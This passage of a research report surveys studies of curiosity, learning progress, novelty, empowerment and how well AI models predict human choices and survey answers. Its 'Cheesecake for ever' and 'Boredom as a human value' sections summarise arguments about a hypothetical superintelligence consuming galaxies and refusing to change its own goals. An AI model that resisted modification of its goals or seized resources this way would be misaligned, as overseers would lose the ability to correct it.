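The drop at high confidence is what almost any theory would predict, since someone who already knows the answer learns nothing from seeing it. The drop at low confidence is more informative. Suppose that a person has one favourite guess and considers 16 other answers equally likely. Seeing the answer gives them this much information on average:

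| Confidence in the favourite guess | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 3.0 |
| 10% | 4.1 |

People aren't most curious about the questions they know least about, as they should be if curiosity followed information gain. Loewenstein's account can explain this, because somebody who knows nothing about a subject may not notice any particular gap in their knowledge. Another explanation is that people are curious when they expect to learn successfully. According to work by Janet Metcalfe and colleagues, described in *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity*, people are most likely to be curious when they feel they are about to learn something.

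Trivia can't show much about learning progress, though, because a person learns each answer in one step, with no gradual improvement to track. The experiment also compares curiosity about different questions at one time, rather than following a person's curiosity about one subject as they get better at it.

### Four families of monsters

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, followed people as they learned. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, whose robots chose activities by learning progress, was a co-author. The team analysed the choices of 382 adults in an online game about four families of monsters. On each turn, players saw a member of one family, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out whether they were right. They played 15 compulsory turns with each family, then chose which family to play with on each of 250 further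 turns.

Three of the families followed a rule that players could learn, and the fourth liked foods at random. The researchers told about half the players to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test at the end. The others got no goal.

| Family | What decides the food | Share of choices, no goal | Share of choices, told to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | The only feature that varies | 33% | 21% |
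| Easy | One of two features that vary | 21% | 19% |
| Hard | Two features in combination | 22% | 23% |
| Random | Nothing | 23% | 37% |

Going by these figures, players don't seem to have generally turned away from what they had mastered. Those without a goal chose the easiest family more than any other, although they had the least left to learn from it. They earned one dollar whatever they did, so some may have wanted to finish the game with little effort. But 52 of the 186 players in this group mastered all three learnable families without being told to learn, and those players preferred the two hardest ones.

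To find out what guided the choices, Ten and colleagues scored each family's attractiveness to a player as

attractiveness = w₁ · success rate + w₂ · learning progress

The success rate covers the player's last 15 guesses about that family, and learning progress is the difference in success rate between the earlier and later parts of those 15. The researchers fitted the weights w₁ and w₂ separately for each player. For over 70% of players, the two measures together explained the choices better than either alone, even after a penalty for the extra weight. Both also remained important when the researchers added a term for how familiar each family had become.

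The improvement is modest. Random guessing would give the family a player picks next a probability of 25%. The scores that Ten and colleagues report imply that a typical model with both measures gave it about 38%, compared with roughly 36% for the best simpler model. So learning progress helps to explain what people choose, but most of the variation in their choices remains unexplained.

The average weight on learning progress was also close to zero, at 0.08 for players without a goal and 0.06 for the others. The standard deviation was about 0.64, so many players must have had negative weights, meaning they tended to avoid families on which their performance was changing. The average weight on success was farther from zero. Players without a goal leaned towards what they were good at, with an average weight of 0.26, while those with a goal leaned towards what they were bad at, with an average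 of −0.23. Averages like these can hide several kinds of people, as *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* points out about research on exploration in general.

Among players whose choices mainly followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of players who mainly chose whatever they were worst at. From about the eightieth turn, the second group increasingly chose the random family instead of the hard one, much as a robot that seeks prediction error would.

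People who wanted to learn spent over a third of their turns on a family that nobody could learn. They had reason to keep trying, since nobody had told them it was random and they expected a test on it. Their own results would also have misled them. If 15 coin-flip guesses are split into seven and eight, the two success rates typically differ by about 26 percentage points through luck alone, so a player could easily mistake a good run for the start of an insight. People who persist with something unlearnable could therefore still be following learning progress, but measuring it badly.

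Ten and colleagues also asked the players how interesting they had found each family. The ratings of players without a goal matched how they had divided their time. This is some evidence that choices reflect interest, although people may infer what they liked from what they remember choosing. Players couldn't leave the game early, so someone bored by all four families still had to pick one 250 times. A choice therefore shows only that one family appealed more than the other three.

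### Progress or novelty?

An earlier experiment suggested that people seek novelty. In 2014 Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb let adults choose among 64 games and asked how much they had improved and how much they expected to improve. Their answers were unrelated to which games they chose next. Participants moved from easier games to harder ones and preferred new games to familiar ones. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) noted in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* that people may be poor judges of their own progress, and calculated it from behaviour instead.

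Fifty-five students played a game in which they clicked where they thought a cartoon character would come out from behind a long hedge. They could switch between three characters whenever they liked. One character's position varied a lot around a fairly stable centre, another stayed close to a centre that often moved, and the third was in between. The game lasted 74 rounds on average, and players got no rewards for correct guesses.

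Players weighed learning progress and novelty differently when leaving a character than when choosing the next one. When learning progress was one standard deviation higher, players were about 12% less likely to switch to another character. Novelty, measured by how often they had already played with the character, had no significant effect on leaving (p = 0.09). But when players decided where to go next, a one-unit advantage in novelty multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 2.4, compared with 1.3 for the same advantage in expected progress. The effect of novelty on these choices weakened as the game went on.

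This is the clearest separation of novelty and learning progress so far. If it holds up, people leave something because they have stopped improving at it, and mostly go to whatever they have seen least, so neither novelty nor progress alone can explain both choices. The same researchers found that young children also use both. In *Exploration in 4-year-old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 children played a similar hiding game on a touchscreen and chose characters that were newer to them and offered more progress. Children who cared more about progress learned better.

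However, the study of adults defined progress as the error on the previous round minus the error on the current one, which makes the result on leaving less secure. If a player is 2 centimetres out and then 10, that counts as strongly negative progress, even if the character's position was a fluke and the player's understanding hasn't changed. Players who quit after a bad miss would produce much the same pattern without keeping track of their learning. Oudeyer's group made a similar complaint about Schmidhuber's 1991 system, which also compared single experiences. The adult study's analysis also left out four people who never switched characters, the clearest cases of people who didn't turn away.

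Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, object to the formula for another reason. They argue that a sudden increase in error should count as a reason to explore, just as a decrease does, so they take the absolute value of the change, as MAGELLAN does. The two versions give different results for a character that has just moved to a new part of the hedge. Errors jump, so the ordinary formula makes the character unattractive just when there is something new to learn about it. Chartouny and colleagues call for experiments to determine which version people use.

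Nearly all the tasks in these studies are also very small. The babies' sequences lasted a minute at most, and the adults who played with monsters or hiding characters had only three patterns to learn, in an hour or less. In such a short time, people master the task, get tired and want a change at about the same time. Crafter, the open-ended game that Lidayan and colleagues used, has much more to discover. In that game, information gain had no reliable relation to how much adults and children explored. The players who explored most successfully reached a wider variety of situations and had more influence over what happened. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that information gain was a poor predictor because a player can gain a lot of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most of those actions do nothing.

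## What keeps interest alive after mastery?

Some people study beetles or play the violin for sixty years and know more about their subject every year. If interest fades with mastery, either these people are still learning or something other than curiosity keeps them going. Both can be true of the same person, which makes the two explanations hard to tell apart.

### Interests that grow with knowledge

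Educational psychologists distinguish individual interest, a person's lasting inclination to return to a subject, from situational interest, which something in the moment sets off. Hidi and Renninger (2006), in *The Four-Phase Model Of Interest Development*, proposed that situational interest can turn into individual interest in four phases. Yan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *From situational interest and state curiosity to personal interest*, describe them in detail:

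1. Triggered situational interest. Something new, surprising or puzzling catches a person's attention. The person needs to know very little about the subject.
2. Maintained situational interest. The person keeps coming back to it, usually with help from a teacher or friends, and begins to see why it matters to them.
3. Emerging individual interest. The person looks for books and experts without prompting and asks their own questions, but may falter when the subject gets difficult.
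4. Well-developed individual interest. The person seeks out difficulties, and what they already know keeps raising new questions. The subject may have become part of how they see themselves.

In this model, knowledge and interest grow together. Yan and colleagues explain that curiosity about a particular question ends with the answer, but someone who knows a lot about a subject notices gaps that a novice would miss. A beginner might ask what a beetle eats, while an expert asks why two nearly identical species never share a tree. The subject stays interesting to the expert because they haven't mastered it.

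Renninger, in *Interest and Motivation in Informal Science Learning*, gives an example that separates the two levels. A 17-year-old who loves physics goes to a student laboratory in Göttingen to work out how a CD player uses a laser. If the technology turned out to have few other applications, the student might stop coming, at least for a while, and still be interested in physics. (The student is a composite of several real ones.)

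Renninger counts "stored value" as part of interest, along with stored knowledge. By the later phases, a person cares about the subject, which could keep them interested even if they ran out of questions. The four-phase model can't show whether caring would be enough, because questions and value develop together and real subjects rarely run out of questions. A subject small enough to master completely, such as noughts and crosses, would be a better test. Most adults who know how to force a draw at it have stopped playing, except with children.

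Jerome Rotgans and Henk Schmidt think that situational interest is a need for knowledge, so it must fall once that need is met. *Behind the times* summarises one of their experiments, in which students' situational interest rose when a teacher posed a problem and fell as they learned about it. On this view, nobody can "maintain" situational interest, as the second phase requires, though a teacher can arouse it again with a new problem.

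Rotgans and Schmidt, in *Interest Development*, tested whether repeatedly arousing situational interest builds individual interest. For four weeks, 187 ten-year-olds in Singapore studied the properties of light, starting each week with a new problem. In one problem, friends at the mouth of a cave argue about whether they need a torch or their eyes will adjust. The pupils' individual interest in science rose by about 0.09 points a week on a five-point scale, and faster in those whose situational interest jumped more when they saw the problems. In a second study, with 129 pupils, individual interest rose by 0.03 points a week in classes that got problems and fell by 0.03 in classes that got the same information without them.

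These effects are tiny. At 0.03 points a week, a pupil would need about 33 weeks to move up one point on the scale. The second study had only two classes in each condition, and the classes given problems also set their own learning goals, which may have caused the difference. Still, the results fit the idea that a lasting interest can develop from many short ones that each end when a question is answered.

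Triggered interest often fades long before mastery. In *Who Benefits, and When?*, Lee (2026) followed 23 third-graders who spent a semester using an AI-supported mathematics program that included games and adjusted its problems to each child. The children's interest in mathematics rose during the first month, but the rise didn't last until the end of the semester, especially among those who had started with little interest. Their test scores improved a lot, most of all during the second month. Lee measured interest only at the start, after one month and after about four, so we can't tell whether it peaked when the children were learning fastest. The program's novelty is a more likely reason for the early rise than anything about mathematics.

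Interest in school subjects also declines over the years, and *Trajectories of subject-interests development and influence factors in higher education* lists several proposed explanations. Hobbies may compete with lessons, schools may not offer what adolescents need, or pupils may concentrate on a few favourite subjects. None of these explanations involves pupils having learned everything. In a 2026 article with the same main title as their original paper, Hidi and Renninger call fluctuations in interest normal. They are surely right, but this makes their model harder to refute, because a spell of boredom in any phase is compatible with it.

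### Enjoying something again

People who reread a novel or rewatch a favourite film seem to enjoy something they can already predict. *Enjoy It Again* (O'Brien, 2019) reports seven studies of such repeats, with 3,356 participants. In one study, some visitors leaving a genetics exhibit at a Chicago museum predicted how much they would enjoy going round again straight away, while others went round again. Those who predicted expected to enjoy it less the second time, but according to Chicago Booth's *Time May Be the Best Treatment for Jealousy*, those who went again enjoyed it as much as their first visit. Enjoyment of repeated films and video games sometimes fell, but by less than people had expected.

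O'Brien considered two explanations. People may like things that have become easy to take in (fluency), or they may notice things they missed the first time. The evidence favoured the second. People's predictions were less accurate at some levels of complexity than at others, and the amount of novelty they found in the repeat partly explained the error. Visitors were still learning from an exhibit they thought they had finished with. When people imagine a second visit, they can replay only what they remember, so they expect it to be duller than it will be.

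If people enjoy repeats because they discover new details, their enjoyment should fade once there are no new details to find, but testing this takes more than one repeat. O'Brien (2026) says in *Bored?* that enjoyment usually declines in experiments where people play the same game or watch the same video over and over. He also describes an experiment in which people ate popcorn one kernel at a time, some with their fingers and some with chopsticks. Those using chopsticks enjoyed the popcorn more than those using their fingers in the first round but not in the second, when chopsticks had become familiar.

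Music may work differently. The listeners in Madison and Schiölde's experiment came to like even the simplest pieces more and more, although they should have run out of new details to notice in those first. So people may like familiar music partly because it is familiar, even when they have nothing left to learn about it. People also choose to hear familiar music again. O'Brien (2021), in *A mind stretched*, mentions playing favourite songs on a loop as an everyday example of repetition.

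The purpose of an activity also matters. In another experiment that O'Brien describes, participants received $25 and spent $5 of it in the same way each day for five days. Many who had to spend it on themselves bought the same coffee each day, and many who had to spend it on others put it in the same tip jar. Happiness faded more slowly for the people who gave. In a follow-up, everyone played the same game and only the recipient of the winnings differed. Again, people tired of it more slowly when they played for a charity. The charity players probably weren't discovering anything that the others weren't. A more natural explanation is that they cared about the result of each round.

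### Having control and gaining it

Control over a thing can also outlast curiosity about it. Empowerment, the measure of control in the corkscrew example, has an exact definition:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(S′; A | s)

- s is the agent's present situation, or state.
- A is the action the agent takes, and S′ is the state that follows.
- I(S′; A | s) is the mutual information between them: how many bits the next state reveals about which action the agent took.
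- p(a) is how often the agent uses each action. The maximum means that the agent gets credit for the mixture of actions that would give it the most influence.

Suppose a lamp has an "on" button and an "off" button. If both always work, an observer can tell from the lamp which button the agent pressed, so the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. If each button does the opposite one time in ten, empowerment drops to 0.53 bits. If the lamp flickers at random whichever button the agent presses, empowerment is zero.

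Empowerment stays at 1 bit even after the agent has pressed the reliable buttons a thousand times. An agent rewarded for its level of empowerment could therefore stay beside the lamp forever if nothing else offered more. An agent rewarded for *increases* in empowerment would lose interest in the lamp once it couldn't gain any more control over it. Similarly, in Schmidhuber's terms, a song that has been learned is still beautiful but no longer interesting.

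The best evidence about control in people comes from the Crafter study by Lidayan and colleagues, published in *PNAS* in November 2026. They compared 24 adults, 26 children aged 8 to 12 and several kinds of AI agent in the same game. Information gain fell and empowerment climbed, while the variety of situations players had been in rose quickly and then levelled off. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety may be the better guide early in exploration, and empowerment later, when players have seen most situations but can still learn how to influence them.

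In this study, empowerment grew as a result of learning. The researchers couldn't work out a player's control from the rules of the game, so they estimated it from the results of the actions the player had tried. For example, a player at a crafting table might have enough wood for a sword or a pickaxe, and eight available actions, six of which would do nothing. Before the player has tried any of them, the estimate is zero, because the calculation treats an untried action as one that could lead anywhere. After the player has made a sword, the estimate is nearly 1 bit, since one action now has a known result. When the player has tried all eight, there are three distinct results (sword, pickaxe, nothing), and the estimate is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Making more swords after that doesn't change the estimate.

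Arithmetic also partly explains the shapes of the curves. The study measures variety by entropy, which grows with the logarithm of the number of situations. A player who divides their time equally among 8 situations has 3 bits of entropy, and needs 16 situations to reach 4 bits and 32 to reach 5. Empowerment is a sum over situations, so each new one can add as much as the last. Variety would therefore level off while empowerment kept climbing, even for a player who discovered new situations at a constant rate. Also, probably few players came close to mastering the game in one short session.

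In their 2025 preprint, Lidayan and colleagues found no reliable link between information gain and progress in the game. In the published *PNAS* version, information gain was correlated with progress among adults, as were variety and empowerment. This correlation was weaker among children. The study therefore no longer supports the view that adults explore for control rather than information. The correlations also don't show what players were seeking, because a player who gets further for any reason, such as skill with a controller, will meet more situations and find more things to do in them.

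Comparing people with agents doesn't settle the question either. Adults explored further than agents trained to seek variety or information, even though each agent had a million steps and the average adult took about 2,700 actions. Lidayan and colleagues take this as a sign that people have better motives for exploring, but the adults' prior knowledge may also explain it, since they already knew, for example, that axes cut wood. The researchers didn't train an agent to seek empowerment, because calculating it takes too much computing power.

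According to the preprint, far more children than adults quit early, including some who were making very rapid progress, so fast learning wasn't enough to hold them. There is somewhat better evidence that control is enjoyable. Lidayan and colleagues cite work by Melnikoff and others linking empowerment to "flow", the feeling of effortless mastery that people can have when absorbed in something. If that is right, mastering some activities makes them more attractive.

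### Opponents that adapt

A thing can stay interesting if it changes as fast as the learner learns. Suppose you play rock–paper–scissors against someone who plays rock 80% of the time and paper and scissors 10% each. You learn this habit and start to win, so she switches to playing paper 80% of the time. The table shows the error in your forecasts of her next move, in bits per round, and how much of that error further learning could remove.

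| Stage | Error | Reducible part |
|---|---|---|
| You expect all three moves equally | 1.58 | 0.66 |
| You have learned that she favours rock | 0.92 | 0 |
| She has just switched to paper | 3.02 | 2.10 |
| You have learned that she favours paper | 0.92 | 0 |
| She plays all three at random, and you know it | 1.58 | 0 |

After her switch, you have more to learn than you did at the start, because you are now confident in forecasts that are wrong. Under a learning-progress theory, the game becomes interesting again as soon as your forecasts start to improve, or at the switch itself if the theory uses the absolute value of learning progress, as Chartouny and colleagues favour.

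In rock–paper–scissors, whether you can keep learning about an opponent depends on how often she changes her habits. If she changes every hundred rounds, you have time to learn each new habit, but if she changes every three, each one is gone before you can learn it, and her play looks like noise. An opponent can also adapt so well that she becomes boring, because the best defence is to play completely at random, which leaves nothing to learn about her next move.

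You might also learn how she adapts. If she always switches to the move that would have beaten your last favourite, you can predict her switches as well as her habits, and only the random part of her play remains unpredictable. The limit on an ideal agent's information gain applies here too. If the agent starts with finite uncertainty about how an opponent changes, it can learn only a finite amount from her, even if she never stops adapting. An opponent can hold a learner's interest indefinitely if her changes keep drawing on something the learner can't foresee but can learn afterwards, such as ideas she gets from other people. Human behaviour in general changes partly this way.

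Two players who improve at about the same rate can keep each other interested for a long time. The self-play system *Absolute Zero* relies on something similar. But if one player learns much faster, it may start to predict the other's improvements.

Schools are in a contest of this kind with students who get AI to do their homework. *AIED's Unfinished Mission (2026)* describes software that could look for signs like large pasted passages or a sudden jump in quality. A determined student could respond by retyping the AI's steps at a believable pace. The paper calls purely technical detection an arms race that its field can't win alone. Such a race can stop being interesting without anyone winning. If retyped work became indistinguishable from honest work, the software would keep making mistakes but could learn nothing more from them.

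### Cheesecake for ever

An agent can also keep wanting something after it has no more reason to investigate it. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It can't calculate the best recipe in advance, so it has to experiment. It might spend a million years and one galaxy on this, never making the same cheesecake twice, until it no longer expects any noticeable improvement. Then it turns all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found, and eats that until the end of time.

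This is one way to resolve what decision theorists call the exploration–exploitation trade-off. Trying something new might reveal a better option, but it uses up a chance to enjoy the best option so far. Suppose an agent has 1,000 cheesecakes left to eat, and each untried recipe has a 1% chance of being 10% tastier than the current favourite. The expected benefit of trying one is 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1, or the pleasure of one favourite cheesecake. If a new recipe usually tastes 20% worse, trying it sacrifices only 0.2 of that pleasure, so the agent should experiment. With 100 cheesecakes left, the expected benefit is only 0.1, so the agent should stick to its favourite. An agent with a billion galaxies explores for far longer, but its chance of finding a better recipe shrinks as it works through the plausible ones, and eventually it stops.

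The agent's curiosity ends just as the theories in this report predict, but its attention to cheesecake doesn't change. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this behaviour is optimal only if the agent counts cheesecakes by how tasty they are, the taste of a recipe doesn't change, and the agent's preferences don't penalise monotony. If each repetition made its favourite slightly less enjoyable, as happened with people eating popcorn, the agent would always have a reason to vary its diet.

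What survives depends on exactly what the agent values. This agent values eating cheesecake, so it keeps making more but doesn't preserve any particular cheesecake. A collector who valued old cheesecake recipes would keep the thousands the eater had rejected.

### Boredom as a human value

Most people would find the eater's life unbearable, but a very intelligent agent might not. In *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI that wants only to make tiny titanium cubes wouldn't feel boredom by default, and that if it did, it would be bored by different things than people are.

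Yudkowsky and Soares argue that boredom helps people by stopping them from repeating the same things, so that they try new ones and learn from them. But an agent can get the same benefit by calculating when a new option is worth trying, as in the cheesecake example, and it would then gain nothing from also feeling bored. It might fully understand that it would come to love novelty if it changed itself, and still refuse. It would judge the change by its present goals, and spending time on novelty for its own sake would mean making fewer cubes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to offering a person a pill that makes opening car doors delightful, which few people would want even though opening car doors is useful.

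O'Brien's results give this some support. In one study, people watched a short virtual walking tour of a city, then chose between watching it again and seeing a different city. Chicago Booth reports that 92% chose the new city, and that most were willing to give up part of their payment, 12% on average, to avoid the repeat. Yet O'Brien chose situations in which people enjoyed a repeat at least as much as the new alternative. He concludes that people misjudge repetition. If he's right, human boredom isn't a very accurate guide even to human enjoyment. But people may instead value having seen something new, and be willing to pay for it. In that case it makes even more sense to call the love of novelty a value rather than a learning strategy.

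The argument is strongest for a mind that starts without boredom. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training could lead a language model to value useful strategies for their own sake, as evolution did with people. Some of today's language models are averse to tedious tasks, so they may already have acquired something that works like boredom. Later systems might not keep it, though. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI with a built-in drive to explore might well replace that drive with a more efficient calculation.

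### Which of these depend on ignorance?

In the table, "ignorance" means reducible error, so it doesn't include noise.

| What holds attention | Example | Does it depend on remaining ignorance? |
|---|---|---|
| New questions within a subject | An expert on beetles | Yes, but answers keep raising new questions |
| Details missed the first time | A second visit to the museum | Yes |
| An opponent that adapts | Rock–paper–scissors | Yes; it ends if the learner can predict the changes or if play becomes random |
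| Gaining control | Trying out tools in Crafter | Mostly; it ends when there is no more control to gain |
| Having control | The lamp with reliable buttons | No |
| Liking what is familiar | A favourite song | Probably not |
| Caring about the result | Giving to the same tip jar every day | No |
| Valuing the thing itself | The best cheesecake | No, once the agent knows which one it wants |
| Surprise, for an agent rewarded for prediction error | A screen of white noise | No; it lasts because learning can't remove the error |

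## How well can humans be predicted, and what is left to learn about them?

Some kinds of interest fade once a learner has nothing left to learn. Whether an AI's interest in people would fade this way depends on how well it can predict them and how much of its remaining error it could remove by learning more. The best models of 2026 predict a person's answers to familiar survey questions almost as well as the person's own answers from two weeks earlier do. They do worse in new situations, and attempts to predict how individual lives turn out have gone badly.

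An average, such as the share of a town that will vote, is usually easier to predict than whether one resident will vote or whether she will be mayor in twenty years, because individual quirks cancel out. If each of 1,000 residents independently has a 60% chance of voting, turnout will be between 57% and 63% about 19 times in 20. But a forecaster who guesses "will vote" for every resident will be wrong about roughly 400 of them. Over a whole life, or in a society where people copy each other, small accidents can add up instead of cancelling out.

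### A model trained on ten million choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present Centaur, the best-known attempt to model human choices in general, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, including 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. Many of the experiments study learning and decisions, for example by having people choose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had seen and done so far.

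The model's score is its average prediction error. The table shows this error as the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the choice the person actually made.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
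| Three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | – |

The rows aren't comparable, since tasks with more possible answers are harder to predict. In the familiar experiments, Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one case. Some of the new tests were similar to the training data, which had no tasks with exactly three slot machines but did have tasks with two and with more than three. The specialised model did badly on the three-machine task because the researchers took its settings from a two-option task.

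When Centaur predicts a choice, it is given what the person did up to that point. Playing through a whole experiment alone is harder, because any choice a person wouldn't make affects everything that follows. Binz and colleagues had Centaur do this in three experiments and found its results similar to people's. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports further tests of this kind and concludes that Centaur's behaviour differs too much from people's for it to replace human participants. In the potion game described earlier, Centaur rarely found the recipes that people worked out.

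Other critics doubt that Centaur works like a mind. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* describes tests in which its short-term memory and reaction times were unlike a human's. According to a news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, where people manage about seven, and could produce "reaction times" of a millisecond. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition, and would fit almost any data with some statistical regularity. These are serious objections to Centaur as a theory of the mind. They matter less to the question of whether people's choices in familiar tasks are predictable, because a model can show that they are without working the way people do.

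Another worry is that Centaur relies on a shortcut, such as a participant's habit of repeating the same button, instead of the task. Earlier critics found that it kept most of its accuracy when they removed the instructions, or everything except past choices. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this with their own Centaur-style models on a wider range of experiments. When they hid what participants had seen and the feedback they had received, the models lost 75.7% of what they had learned and did worse than chance. So shortcuts probably explain only part of these models' success.

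### Asking people the same question twice

Centaur predicts what a participant will do next in an experiment, but it has no other information about that person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate particular individuals. An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours, and a language model was then given the transcript and answered questions as that person. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, the simulations matched the person's answer 69% of the time.

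That accuracy is better than it looks, because participants gave the same answers only 81% of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later. If somebody answers "agree" one week and "neutral" another, a single prediction based on their lasting opinions can't match both answers. Park and colleagues therefore divided the simulations' accuracy by people's own consistency, which gave the widely quoted figure of 85%.

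Researchers call the best achievable accuracy the noise ceiling. People's agreement with themselves gives only a rough idea of where it is. Suppose that 100 people answer a yes-or-no question twice, without remembering their first answer, and 68 answer the same way both times. At least two explanations fit:

- Everyone leans one way and gives their favoured answer 80% of the time. The chance of two matching answers is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model that knew which way each person leaned would be right 80% of the time.
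- Thirty-six people have firm opinions, and the other 64 answer as if tossing a coin. All of the first group and half of the second match, which is 36 + 32 = 68. No model could be right more than 68% of the time on average.

So the ceiling on a model's accuracy could be anywhere from 68% to 80%. If everyone leans towards one answer but doesn't always give it, a perfect model would score 118% of people's self-agreement, so there would still be something to learn at a normalised score of 100%. More generally, the ceiling lies between the rate of self-agreement and its square root, however many answers people can choose from, as long as a person's two answers are independent and their leanings don't change in between.

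Park and colleagues have since rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. The simulations were right 60.4% of the time when given only demographic facts such as age and race, and 72.8% when given the interview and the person's other survey answers. A smaller open model that the researchers trained on participants' own responses reached 75.2%. In this version's analysis, participants agreed with their own answers 79.5% of the time. By the square-root rule, the ceiling is between 79.5% and about 89%, so the best model could improve by about 4 to 14 percentage points.

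More information about each person may not close that gap. Removing a random four fifths of the interview lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. So a fifth of a long interview seems almost as useful as the whole, at least for predicting answers to this survey.

The simulations did much worse on games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average error was between 0.27 and 0.29, about the same as guessing the group's average for everyone (0.28). But when people played again, their choices differed from their first ones by only 0.21, so they must have had stable tendencies that the simulations missed. This is some of the clearest evidence of reducible error in predicting people, though it comes from five very simple games.

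### Digital twins and questions nobody has asked before

A "digital twin" in this field is a model that stands in for one real person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran the largest test, with 19 new studies on subjects from hiring algorithms to misinformation. Each twin had access to its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The researchers measured the gap between the twin's answer and the person's as a share of the scale's range, and subtracted it from 1 to get the accuracy. If the person chose 5 on a 1-to-7 scale and the twin chose 6, the accuracy was 0.83.

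| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The 500 answers hardly improved the twins' accuracy, but they did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins' answers track differences between people. If two people rate themselves 2 and 4, twins that answer 3 and 5 are off by one point on average, just like twins that answer 3 and 3, but they put the two people in the right order.

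The twins predicted averages poorly too. Their mean answer to a question was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the human mean. According to Peng and colleagues, asking about ten real people would give a similarly accurate average. The twins were also consistently too rational, too well informed and too trusting of other people.

The same group of twins had looked much better in an earlier test. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports 72% accuracy in that test, which is 88% of people's own consistency. The test didn't compare the twins with a model given only demographics, so it couldn't show how much they captured about each individual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns of the same problem in predicting personality from people's writing. Most people are close to average on most traits, so a model can get a low error by always guessing near the average.

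The newer work by Park and colleagues partly answers Peng's criticism. When they gave Opus 5.5 only demographics, its answers matched those of a generic simulation 75% of the time and those of the person it was imitating 61% of the time. With interviews and surveys, it matched the simulation 64% of the time and the person 73%. So a model can learn about an individual if it has the right information. But Park's team tested survey questions on broad attitudes, while Peng's tested new situations, and that difference may matter more than the choice of model. Peng's team also got modest results at best from several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro.

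A study called HugAgent tested predictions in familiar and new situations separately. According to Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), a Chinese news report, researchers from MIT and elsewhere interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance and housing. The best model correctly predicted 77.6% of people's current beliefs but only 68.6% of their answers in new hypothetical situations. After two weeks, people agreed with their own earlier answers 85.7% of the time. On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly predicted the direction of a changing opinion 89% of the time, but did no better than chance at predicting whether an opinion would change. More rounds of interviews didn't reliably improve predictions, and made one model slightly less accurate.

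In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built simulated respondents from a panel's survey answers up to 2023, then compared their answers with those the same people gave later. The simulations matched the overall spread of answers better than they matched individuals' answers, especially on subjects tied to stable values.

### Is the plateau really a ceiling?

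Nobody can repeat most experiments on the same person under the same conditions, because the person has learned from the first attempt. Instead, researchers can train increasingly powerful models on more and more data and see where improvement levels off. Oh and Gobet did this with the data behind Centaur. Each time they doubled the training data for their largest model, its error fell by less: by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and then 0.008 nats per choice. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.)

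On familiar experiments, the eight models compared most closely predicted people's choices almost equally well, although the largest had over 20 times as many parameters as the smallest. They typically gave those choices a probability of 58% to 60%. On 18 experiments that weren't in the training data, they gave 36% to 45%, and larger models were clearly better. The smaller models' extra error on these experiments was reducible, since a larger model avoided it with the same information. It is unknown whether the largest model was near the limit of how well choices in the new experiments can be predicted.

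A later result suggests caution even about the familiar experiments. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) built a model called CORE from a few old ideas in psychology. It has several layers of memory, each of which records only what it failed to predict. The current context determines what CORE stores, retrieves and forgets. CORE has about 100,000 times fewer parameters than Centaur, yet it predicted new participants' choices better in 47 of 62 studies, and its total error was about a third lower.

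Some of that improvement probably comes from CORE's training data. Binz and Schulz trained CORE on about 7 million choices from Psych-201, a newer collection introduced in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), and tested it on new participants in the same experiments. Centaur was trained on more choices, but from an older collection, so some of the test experiments were probably new to it. An ordinary neural network of about CORE's size, trained on the same data as CORE, also had a lower total error than Centaur. But CORE predicted better than that network in every study, and its total error was 20% lower. So when one kind of model stops improving, a better-designed one may still learn more.

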